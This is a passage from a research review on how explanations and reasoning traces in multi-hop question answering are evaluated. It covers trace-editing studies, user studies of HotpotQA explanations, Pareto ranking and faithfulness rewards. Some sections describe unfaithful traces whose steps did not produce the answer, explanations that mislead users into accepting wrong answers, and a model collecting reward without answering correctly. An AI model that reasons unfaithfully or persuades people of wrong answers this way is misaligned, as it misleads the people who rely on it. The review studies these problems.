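| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

When the trace and the evidence conflict, the same model with the same trace usually follows the trace in one setting but follows the evidence far more often in the other. For two of the three models, most of this difference comes from the order of the text, because the separate call puts the evidence last. A test that only removed the trace would instead suggest that models use it about equally in both settings. A measurement of how much a model's answer depends on its trace therefore applies to that model only in the setting tested.

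Greater dependence on the trace is not always better. When a model continues from an existing trace, its answers depend heavily on that trace, so they often repeat a conclusion that the current evidence contradicts.

Better evidence helps more if the model receives it before writing the trace. Qwen3-8B's exact-match score on MuSiQue was 35.0 with the full context. It rose to 39.5 when the researchers removed the distractors after the model had written its trace, and to 47.0 when they removed them beforehand. Much of the evidence's effect on the answer seems to come from its effect on the trace.

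Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested intermediate steps more directly, using made-up names so that models could not answer from memory. Suppose the context says that Zorvel's teacher is Grunkum, that Grunkum's rival is Plimsa and that Tavrik's rival is Modesh. The question asks for the rival of Zorvel's teacher. The model writes "Grunkum" as its first step, and the researchers change this to "Tavrik", delete what follows and let the model continue. If the model uses the edited step, it should answer "Modesh". On questions of two to six hops, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of these edits.

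In a second test, the researchers kept the written words unchanged and altered the model's internal activations. They recorded the activations as the model wrote the alternative name, then copied them into the original run where it had written the original name. The model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activations to a random position. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the steps. But the copying method could account for some of the difference between the two tests, because even changing the internal representation of the original fact in the context produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

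Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as questions got longer. Copying activations produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on two-hop questions and 29.7% on six-hop questions, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are small and were tested on artificial lookup tasks, and the analysis includes only questions they had answered correctly, so the percentages may not apply to HotpotQA.

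Replacing the whole trace is a cruder test. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B traces from other questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered 43% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% with its own traces and 50% with no trace. It could often answer correctly without a relevant trace, but this does not mean that it ignored its own trace on those problems. It may have worked from the question only because the substitute trace was obviously useless.

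Yamaguchi also checked the model's own traces by hand and found 33 wrong answers among the 1,201 problems with correct traces. To make answers follow traces more closely, he used a method that favours words the trace makes more likely. If *q* is the question, *r* the trace and *y* a possible next word, the adjusted probability is proportional to:

- *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*) × [*p*(*y* | *q*, *r*) ÷ *p*(*y* | *q*)]

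This corrected 10 of the 33 answers. It corrected none of the 110 wrong answers that came with incorrect traces, since following an incorrect trace more closely does not fix the trace's errors.

### A sound trace that did not produce the answer

In the original film example, the mismatch between trace and answer suggests that the model did not use the trace's conclusion to answer, although it may simply have written the wrong title. When the trace and answer agree, there is no mismatch to suggest that the model reached its answer another way.

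Suppose a model writes the same five steps and correctly answers *Moonstruck*. All three links hold, and even a perfect checker would accept the trace. But the model might have based its answer on recalled release dates, inferring that *Moonstruck* had the older director because it came out more than 20 years before *Please Give*. The steps would then justify the answer even though the model didn't use them to reach it.

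Models can also work through several hops without writing anything down. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions of up to four hops directly. Just before the answer, the network contained information about all the intermediate entities. It handled earlier hops in shallower layers and later hops in deeper ones. A model with this ability could work out an answer internally and write correct steps that did not contribute to it.

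A researcher could test the film example by changing Jewison's birth year to 1966 in both the passage and the trace, and reversing the comparison in the fifth step. A model that guesses from release dates should still answer *Moonstruck*, which would show that the trace is unfaithful. If the model switched to *Please Give*, it might have used the trace or read the new date in the passage. Changing only the trace would distinguish these possibilities, but it would create the kind of conflict Li and colleagues studied, where the result depends on how the researcher asks for the answer. The test would also need many questions, because a guess between two films is right half the time.

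*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) combines checks of justification with a test of this kind. Its score measures whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whether the whole trace entails the answer, and whether editing one claim changes the answer in the predicted direction. By default, an edit can change at most 20% of a step's characters, and it cannot reveal the expected new answer. The score gives only limited credit to a trace that entails the answer but has no measurable effect on it. The model that guessed *Moonstruck* from the release dates would pass both checks of justification but fail the editing test.

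## Do higher scores mean explanations that help people?

An explanation can match the gold facts, support the answer and reflect how the system found it, yet still do little to help a reader. Checking whether it helps requires testing it with people. Schuff and colleagues have run two such studies on HotpotQA systems. In 2020 they measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and in 2022 they asked people what they thought of the explanations.

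### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the 2020 study, 40 participants each judged 25 questions from HotpotQA's development set. They saw a question, an answer and the supporting facts selected for it, and said whether the answer was correct. Each participant saw only one of four conditions: the Qi baseline, the same baseline trained with the added loss term, the Select and Forget model, or the gold annotations. The researchers dropped the 12.1% of responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes, or came from participants who already knew the answer.

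Three of the measures matter most here:

- Correct judgements: the share of all judgements in which the participant was right about the answer
- Wrong answers accepted: the share of all judgements in which the participant accepted a wrong answer
- Overestimation: the share of answers the participant accepted, minus the share that were actually correct

Participants did better with both modified models than with the Qi baseline. The table shows the differences in percentage points:

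| Change from the Qi baseline | Added loss term | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | +10.79 | +9.17 |
| Wrong answers accepted | −6.43 | −9.25 |
| Right answers rejected | −4.36 | +0.08 |

The last row follows from the other two, because the only possible mistakes are accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. All of Select and Forget's improvement came from participants accepting fewer wrong answers. Participants made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the added loss term. They overestimated the Qi baseline by 2.93 points and the model with the loss term by 0.87, but underestimated Select and Forget by 6.40. Underestimating a model is probably the safer error when a wrong answer could do harm.

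Schuff (2024) adds in the dissertation *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* that participants took 4.2 seconds less per question with Select and Forget than with the Qi baseline, so longer reading time does not explain their better judgments.

Both modified models have a lower joint F1 than the Qi baseline, so a developer who chose by joint F1 would have picked the system with which people made the most mistakes. The explanations may not be the only cause of this difference, because the systems also gave different answers to the 25 questions. If a system gives fewer wrong answers, people have fewer to accept, even if its explanations are no better. A cleaner test would show every group the same mixture of right and wrong answers and change only the explanations. The study was also small, with an average of ten participants per condition.

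### Three systems and six possible rankings

Schuff and colleagues then ranked the systems by each automatic score and by each of ten human measures, and looked for rankings that were identical or exactly reversed. They called a relation undesirable if a better score meant a worse human result. Every F1 score had at least one undesirable relation. There were none for FARM, which measures whether removing cited sentences changes the answer, or for LocA, which measures whether the answer lies in a cited sentence. Joint F1 ranked the systems in exactly the reverse order of correct human judgements.

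The dissertation describes this as a comparison of all four conditions, but the results fit only the three systems. The gold condition has a perfect joint F1 and also sets the upper bound for correct judgements, so the rankings could not have been exact opposites if they had included it. The figures for the three systems alone also reproduce the published correlation of −0.97 between joint F1 and correct judgements.

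There are only six ways to rank three systems. The published relations imply that four of these rankings have an undesirable relation with at least one human measure. The other two, which both put the Qi baseline last, have none. A score that ranked the systems at random would therefore have a one-in-three chance of doing as well as FARM and LocA.

Support recall, an ordinary HotpotQA measure, also ranks the Qi baseline last and has no undesirable relations, although a system can raise it just by citing more sentences. The study is a good reason to doubt that a higher joint F1 means a system helps users more. It is much weaker evidence that FARM and LocA would identify the most helpful system in another group of systems.

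### What people thought of fifteen systems

The second study covered more systems but relied mainly on opinions. Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowd workers in the United States to rate ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones made from the gold annotations. Each worker saw 25 questions answered by a single system, so every system had five raters.

For each question, the workers marked the answer as correct or incorrect and rated two statements on a seven-point scale. One was that the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct, which the researchers call utility. The other was that it helped them understand how the model came up with the answer, which they call consistency. At the end, the workers rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

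The researchers compared these ratings with the automatic scores using Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two measures rank the same items. Leaving aside ties, it is:

- τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Schuff's dissertation lists the exact values:

| Automatic score | Consistency | Answer correctness | Usability | Utility |
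|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Support F1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Joint F1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| LocA | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Most correlations in the study are below 0.5, and Schuff and colleagues conclude that these proxy scores reflect people's ratings poorly. But on every rating, joint F1 does better than the other three scores in the table, including LocA, which had looked more promising in 2020.

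LocA may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers did not have the positions of the leaderboard systems' answers, so they searched for each answer's text in the cited sentences instead. The S2G-large system has an answer F1 of 80.2 and a support F1 of 87.6 but a LocA of only 0.12, about the same as an artificial system that pairs random answers with gold sentences. Since the gold answers are nearly always in the gold sentences, S2G-large's answers should usually be in its cited sentences too. A difference in text formatting probably prevented the search from finding them.

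Disagreement among the workers also limits how high any correlation can be. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 for answer correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. Schuff and colleagues argue that this level of agreement is acceptable because they wanted to capture subjective opinions, not produce clean annotations. That is reasonable, but with only five people rating each system, one unusually generous or strict rater can noticeably change its average.

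The artificial systems show more clearly what joint F1 misses. The table compares their average ratings with those of FE2H on ALBERT, the leaderboard system in the study with the highest joint F1:

| System | Joint F1 | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 76.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 97.5 |
| Gold answers, gold sentences | 100.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
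| Gold answers, every sentence | 11.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Gold answers, random sentences | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random answers, gold sentences | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random answers, random sentences | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |

When random answers came with gold sentences, workers said the explanations helped them decide whether the answer was correct (5.4) but not understand how the model had reached it (2.1). This is expected, since the gold sentences show that a random answer is wrong. Joint F1 is close to 0 for both this system and the one with random sentences, but their utility ratings differ by 2.5 points.

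The system that cited every sentence gave workers about 41 sentences per question. They rated it slightly more usable than the gold explanations, but took 75 seconds per question instead of 41 seconds. With five raters per system, the difference in usability could easily be chance.

Among the real systems, joint F1 seems to be a poor predictor of utility. Five of them have the same average utility of 6.3, although their joint F1 scores range from 59.2 to 73.2. AMGN has a joint F1 of 74.2 but a utility of only 5.6. The overall correlation of 0.37 is probably due in large part to the artificial systems, which differ much more from one another.

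### Which measures vary together

Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why some measures rise and fall together. A measure's loading is its correlation with a factor. The analysis sorted 20 automatic scores and human measures into four groups:

- Answers: the four answer scores (loadings of 0.97 to 0.98) and the workers' judgements of answer correctness (0.80)
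- Supporting facts: the four support scores (0.82 to 0.97), joint exact match (0.58) and joint F1 (0.55)
- Opinions of the explanation: consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), joint recall (0.64), utility (0.63), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53) and, very weakly, completion time (0.24)
- Length: the numbers of words and sentences in the explanation (both 0.95)

The answer scores and people's judgements of the answers share a factor, which suggests that answer F1 measures roughly what it is supposed to. The support scores vary together, but no human rating varies closely with them. Joint F1, which is used to rank the leaderboard, shares a factor with the support scores but not with any human rating.

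This result is only limited evidence against joint F1, because the published table lists only one loading for each measure. Joint F1's loading of 0.55 means that the supporting-facts factor accounts for 30% of its variation (0.55²), leaving 70% that other factors could help explain. Joint F1 is calculated from joint precision and joint recall, both of which are grouped with people's opinions, and it correlates with the consistency ratings at 0.56. The number of factors is also uncertain. Only four of the 14 methods for choosing it favoured four factors, though no other number had more support.

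### Goodhart's law on the leaderboard

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. On HotpotQA, selecting better evidence may at first raise a system's joint F1 and make its explanations more helpful. Once developers choose designs by joint F1, they may also keep changes that raise the score without helping readers, such as having the system learn which redundant sentences annotators tended to mark. The score would then be a worse measure of how helpful the explanations are.

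To look for this effect, Schuff and colleagues grouped the leaderboard systems by submission date and calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings in each group. They used five one-year windows, starting every six months from January 2019 to January 2021. The correlations fell from moderately positive to much lower and sometimes negative values. The researchers see this as evidence that joint F1 lost validity as developers competed on it.

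The decline is consistent with Goodhart's law, but the evidence is weak. The ten systems span three years, so an average window contains only about three. Three systems form three pairs, so reversing the order of one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.33. Neighbouring windows also overlap by six months, so a few unusual systems can look like a steady trend.

A simpler possible explanation is that later systems were closer together in quality, so small differences between raters had more effect on how the systems ranked. That would lower the correlation even if nobody had tried to exploit the score. One way to separate these explanations would be to check whether the correlation also fell for a score that developers were not trying to raise, such as the number of answers inside cited sentences.

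The systems are also old, and all of them select sentences from the supplied paragraphs, so the correlations and their decline may not hold for language models that write their own explanations.

### Why people can like an explanation that misleads them

The utility rating records whether workers felt an explanation helped them decide, not whether they decided correctly. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision-support systems and rated it more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. They also cite Scharrer and colleagues, who found that lay readers were more convinced by easy scientific arguments than by difficult ones, and more likely to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge. An easy-to-follow explanation may therefore get a high rating partly because it makes people less inclined to check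 it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this directly in question answering. They gave 308 participants eight difficult factual questions each, with responses from an invented language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, meaning a paragraph arguing for the answer, and some included links to sources. The table shows how often participants submitted the correct answer, in percent. The last column is the mean of the other two:

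| Response | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. When a response had an explanation but no sources, participants rated its justification almost the same for right answers (an average of 5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51), so these ratings did not show which answers to trust.

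Explanations that encourage agreement can still improve people's overall accuracy if the model is usually right. Here, they raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, so they would help on average as long as the model was wrong less than about 70% of the time. But the benefit would come from people agreeing more often, not from getting better at spotting mistakes, and the added errors would be on questions the model got wrong, where people most needed a warning.

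Some explanations did help participants notice that the model was wrong. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

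### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied reasoning traces as well. Their 125 participants judged answers from DeepSeek R1 to science and mathematics problems that were meant to be too hard for them to solve. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Depending on the group, the answers came with nothing else, the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it:

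| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results for one-sided arguments fit this fairly well, since people who saw them accepted more right and wrong answers alike. The conclusion about traces is harder to accept, because participants who saw them accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments on both sides. People who saw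 summaries also judged both right and wrong answers slightly better than those who saw no explanation.

The group shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which makes such arguments a promising option. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so each group's rate of correct judgements has a margin of error of around seven points, similar to the 6.6-point difference between the best and worst groups.

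When participants in the study said that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said that it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers but judged 66.7% correctly. Participants rated each trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer. The results therefore don't prove that finding a trace helpful made their judgement worse. Either way, a developer who chose traces by these ratings could easily choose the ones whose answers people accept too readily.

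### Citations and evidence that people can check

In other recent studies, explanations and citations also made responses look better. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's statements as more accurate and its output as more reliable when it showed citations or code. But these ratings measured perceived accuracy, which could rise just as much for false statements.

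People do not always notice whether a citation supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between responses from language models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim were positively associated with preference (coefficient 0.29), but so were irrelevant citations (0.27). By contrast, participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. They also trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

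These two results may be compatible. Many of the irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* were on a related topic or differed only slightly from the claim, whereas a random citation can be obviously out of place. Irrelevant citations that look related are probably the greater danger in multi-hop questions, because a sentence can mention the right entity and still leave out the fact that connects that entity to the answer.

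Sources can only expose such gaps if people read them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open links may be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a deployed system cannot guarantee.

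Evidence is easier to check when it is shown next to the answer. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images of documents and highlights the regions it used. Seventeen participants correctly identified 88% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Using only the highlighted regions, they could work out the correct answer in 88% of the cases where the system was right and 15% of those where it was wrong. Participants did not judge answers without an explanation in any of the study's four parts, so it is unclear how much the highlighting improved their judgement.

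*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also suggests that people value evidence more than written explanations of it. Participants rated written explanations as more helpful than none, but when they described how they had made their decisions, they wrote mainly about the evidence. They often found the explanations useful as summaries when they agreed with the evidence.

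HotpotQA's supporting facts are closer to this kind of evidence than to a paragraph that argues for an answer, so there is some reason to expect them to help readers. But readers can check only what the system shows them, and in the Ghanzi example the system did not show the sentence with the answer.

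## How should several scores be reported?

Different scores can favour different systems. Schuff and colleagues advise against averaging the scores, partly because they may be on different scales. In their 2022 paper, they propose publishing every score and ranking systems by Pareto fronts.

### Ranking by Pareto fronts

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other system dominates, and all of them share first place. To rank the rest, evaluators set those systems aside, find the ones that no remaining system dominates, and give them second place. They repeat this until every system has a rank.

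Suppose a benchmark reports answer accuracy, support (how often the cited facts establish the answer) and dependence (how often the answer changes when evaluators remove the cited facts). Four invented systems have these scores:

| System | Answer accuracy | Support | Dependence | Product of the three | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.341 | 1 |
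| C | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.289 | 2 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 1 |

A has the best answers, D has the best support and B has the highest dependence, so all three are on the first front. B scores higher than C on every measure, so C is alone on the second front. Multiplying or averaging the scores puts C second overall, ahead of A and D.

The two rankings serve different purposes. The fronts show that B is a better choice than C, however a user weights the scores. But if B became unavailable, a user who cares about all three scores might well prefer C to A or D, and only the product suggests this. C would also move up to the first front with its scores unchanged, because only B dominated it.

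Pareto fronts need no weights, and rescaling a score does not affect them. They also work with ordered ratings that have no fixed distance between steps, such as a seven-point agreement scale. Schuff and colleagues expect them to reduce the harm described by Goodhart's law, because a change that raises one score but lowers others would be visible. They cite research by Choi and colleagues in which managers made better decisions when their pay depended on several measures of a goal instead of one. The idea that AI developers would respond in the same way is still a hypothesis.

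### How HotpotQA's ranking changes

Schuff and colleagues ranked the systems from their 15-system user study in several ways. The table compares the nine real systems that select supporting facts. The first three columns give each system's place among the nine, and the last two give its front among all 15 systems, including the artificial ones:

| System | Joint F1 | LocA | Usability | Front, automatic scores | Front, human measures |
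|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AMGN | 2 | 3 | 4= | 2 | 2 |
| Longformer | 3 | 8 | 4= | 3 | 1 |
| S2G-large | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| HGN | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Text-CAN | 6 | 4 | 4= | 4 | 1 |
| SAE | 7 | 6 | 4= | 5 | 2 |
| IRC | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| GRN | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

FE2H on ALBERT ranks first by all three criteria, so a developer could choose it without deciding which criterion matters most. The order of the other systems depends heavily on the criterion. S2G-large ranks fourth by joint F1, third by usability and last by LocA, which measures whether answers lie in the cited sentences. Schuff and colleagues highlight this case, but a failed text match probably explains the low LocA. HGN, which ranks fifth by joint F1 but second by both LocA and usability, is a safer example.

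The gold outputs rank first on joint F1 and LocA but only ninth of 14 systems on usability in the published table (eighth in the text). Schuff and colleagues conclude that their participants' needs differ from those assumed in HotpotQA. They may be right, but with five raters per system the exact rank means little. All but one of the systems ranked above the gold outputs scored within seven points of them on a 100-point scale.

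### How a poor system can reach the first front

Eight of the 15 systems reached the first front on the human measures, including the artificial one that pairs random answers with gold sentences, despite its very low usability rating. Participants judged its answers fairly quickly (44.4 seconds per question) and with fairly little effort (4.6 on a nine-point scale), and it reached the front because no other system matched it on both. Its answers were probably quick and easy to judge because they were obviously wrong.

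This system reached the front without having the best result on any of the six measures. A system that has the best result on one score is always on the front, however bad its other scores are. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit this by optimizing a single score. They suggest looking for a system that creates a new front ahead of the current one. In the invented example, such a system would need at least 0.80 for answers, 0.75 for support and 0.65 for dependence.

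Tiny differences can also decide which front a system is on. In the published averages, HGN beats IRC on five of the six human measures and ties it at 6.3 on the sixth, utility. IRC can be on the first front only if its utility rating was slightly higher before rounding. Its place therefore seems to rest on less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, though Schuff and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a combination of strengths.

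The same problem affects automatic scores. An accuracy of 75% on HotpotQA's 7,405 test questions has a margin of error of about one point, as large as the gap between B and C in the invented example. If C had scored 0.76 instead of 0.74, it would have joined the first front. Evaluators should therefore publish margins of error and treat a system as dominated only when the differences are larger than chance could easily explain.

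Adding scores makes the ranking less informative. If 15 systems had completely unrelated scores, about three of them would be on the first front by chance with two scores, six with three scores and 13 with six scores. With the human measures, only eight are on the first front because the measures are partly correlated. Schuff and colleagues recommend adding scores only when there are enough systems to compare. A minimum standard, such as an answer accuracy of at least 50%, would also help by excluding the system with random answers before the ranking began.

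### Counting right answers with and without support

A four-way table supplies what separate averages leave out. It counts questions by whether the answer is right and whether the explanation supports it.

For HotpotQA, anyone can build a version of this table from the exact match scores for the answer, the support and the two jointly, all of which Barati and colleagues also define for their multilingual version. Suppose a system has an answer exact match of 70%, a support exact match of 60% and a joint exact match of 45%. The other three cells follow by subtraction:

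| | Gold sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45% | 70 − 45 = 25% |
| Wrong answer | 60 − 45 = 15% | 100 − 45 − 25 − 15 = 15% |

This version has the same faults as the annotations, since some of the 25% may have good evidence that the annotators didn't mark. A better table would use a judgement of whether the selected sentences establish the answer.

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) includes such a table for a different task that also requires combining records. Each case is a financial transaction, and the system must work out what, if anything, went wrong. For instance, a company may have paid an invoice twice, or a payment may never have reached the bank. The evidence is spread over 14 tables of invoices, approvals, payments and bank transactions. All the data are synthetic and a program introduced the errors, so the evaluator knows which records each diagnosis requires.

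The main system follows recorded links between transactions to collect evidence, then passes it to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a diagnosis. Leaving out nine technical failures, the results on 428 test cases were:

| | Sufficient evidence retrieved | Insufficient evidence retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 64 | 254 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 15 | 95 |

Ghawate uses the table to locate failures. When the diagnosis was wrong, the system had usually failed to retrieve the evidence (95 cases) and had seldom reasoned badly from sufficient evidence (15 cases). A developer who saw only an accuracy score might have replaced the language model instead of improving the search. The method depends on never counting a correct diagnosis as proof that the search worked.

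The table also gives reason to doubt the evidence standard. The model was right in 81% of the cases with sufficient evidence and 73% of those without it, a surprisingly small difference. Ghawate acknowledges that the standard may require more records than a diagnosis needs, or that the model may have used shortcuts. The 254 correct diagnoses without sufficient evidence are therefore not all lucky guesses.

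Giving credit only when both parts are right would reduce this table to one figure, 64 of 428 cases, or 15%. That suits an auditor, who cannot use a diagnosis without the records behind it. But it treats the 254 right diagnoses with incomplete evidence the same as the 95 wrong ones, although someone deciding which transactions to investigate first would value them very differently. Like joint exact match, it gives no credit for sufficient evidence with a wrong diagnosis.

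### The evidence ladder

Ghawate also proposes an "evidence ladder", which scores a system at four levels:

| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome correctness | Is the diagnosis right? | 72.44% |
| 2. Evidence access | Did the search retrieve all the required records? | 36.38% |
| 3. Evidence sufficiency | Does the evidence returned with the diagnosis meet the full standard? | 5.72% |
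| 4. Semantic support | Do the cited records support what the model wrote about the cause? | Not measured |

The drop from 72% to 6% is a strong reason to publish more than the first figure. Another system in the study, a conventional classifier, reached 95.44% on the first level but has no score on the others because it returns no records. Its accuracy would still put it on the first Pareto front.

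However, Ghawate scores each level separately, and a case need not pass them in order, so the 5.72% is not the share of cases with both a right diagnosis and sufficient evidence. That share seems to be even lower, since only seven of the system's 318 right diagnoses came with correct and complete evidence. The ladder therefore works best alongside a four-way table.

The fourth level is closest to what a reader of an explanation needs and the hardest to automate. The model cited only records it had received, which shows that the records exist but not that they support its claims.

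### Why developers still need a single number

A developer who has trained 20 versions of a model can release only one. A Pareto front might narrow the choice to eight, but the developer still needs another way to choose between those. A single number matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so each response needs one total reward.

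A developer can use a single number to choose a system without treating it as a measure of general quality. The developer can state a weighted sum, or set minimum standards and then maximize one score. In the invented example, B is the most accurate system with support of at least 0.65, but raising that minimum to 0.72 selects D. Either rule makes the developer's priorities visible, and other people can apply their own rules if the separate scores are public.

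Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, use a sum. They train models to write a plan, a list of cited documents, their reasoning and an answer. The reward has four parts, each between 0 and 1 and all with equal weight:

- Format: 1 if the response has the required sections in order.
- Citations: 1 for exactly the gold documents, 0.5 for any other list that includes at least one of them, and 0 otherwise.
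- Faithfulness: the share of four checks that the response passes, according to a language model. They cover whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it stays within the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether it leads to the answer.
- Answer: 1 for an exact match with the gold answer.

A sum can hide almost complete failure on one part. By the end of training, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, earned an average of 0.97 for format, 0.48 for citations, 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.07 for answers. Its total was 2.40 out of 4, although it almost never answered correctly. Multiplying the four averages would give about 0.03. But a product makes a poor training signal for such a model, because nearly every response would score 0 and the scores would rarely separate better attempts from worse ones.

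Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, evaluate models with a single "truthful helpfulness score", which they adopt from earlier work. The models may decline to answer, and declining counts as correct when the evidence is incomplete. If *c* is the share of correct responses, *h* is the share of wrong answers, and *c*₀ and *h*₀ are the same shares before training, the formula simplifies to:

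- Truthful helpfulness = *c* − (*c*₀ ÷ *h*₀) × *h*

Gui and colleagues' score contains a weight that depends on the starting model, although they present the score as a way to avoid arbitrary weights. Averaged over their three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B began with 62.3% correct and 30.4% wrong, so each wrong answer lowers the score as much as 2.05 correct answers raise it. Qwen2.5-7B began with 67.8% correct and 16.2% wrong, so each wrong answer offsets 4.19 correct ones.

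The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose one trained model answers 80% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, and another answers 84% correctly and 11.5% wrongly. The second scores slightly higher with Llama's weight (60.4 against 59.5), but the first scores higher with Qwen's (38.1 against 35.8). Yet the harm a wrong answer does to a user doesn't depend on how the model performed before training.

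### Do accuracy and faithfulness trade off?

Both studies also test whether rewarding faithful reasoning makes answers less accurate. They use "faithful" mainly to mean that the evidence supports the written steps. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the trace reveals how the model computed its answer.

Liu and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness in models with seven billion parameters. They trained models on four response formats and tested each on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Both scores rose in all 12 comparisons with the untrained model. With the full format on HotpotQA, exact match rose from 56.5% to 64.1%, and the share of traces that the judge accepted rose from 83.3% to 96.3%.

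Most of this improvement did not come from the faithfulness reward. With only that reward removed, the same model still reached 62.5% and 94.8%. Across the 12 comparisons, adding the reward raised accuracy by an average of 1.75 points and faithfulness by 1.89. These gains are consistent, but they come from only four pairs of trained models, so one lucky training run would affect three of the comparisons.

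The same language model supplied the faithfulness reward and the final faithfulness score, so the trained models may partly have learned its preferences. As a check, two people applied the four criteria to 500 MuSiQue traces from the largest model, and the judge agreed with them on 93% of the decisions. This supports the results for that model, but it doesn't show that the judge was equally reliable on the smaller ones, where the two scores came apart in both directions:

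| Model and format | Benchmark | Exact match before → after | Faithfulness before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, no plan | HotpotQA | 1.3 → 0.0 | 4.3 → 83.8 |
| 0.5B, no plan | MuSiQue | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 90.8 |
| 3B, no citation list | HotpotQA | 38.5 → 53.1 | 70.0 → 7.3 |
| 3B, no citation list | MuSiQue | 17.4 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 0.8 |

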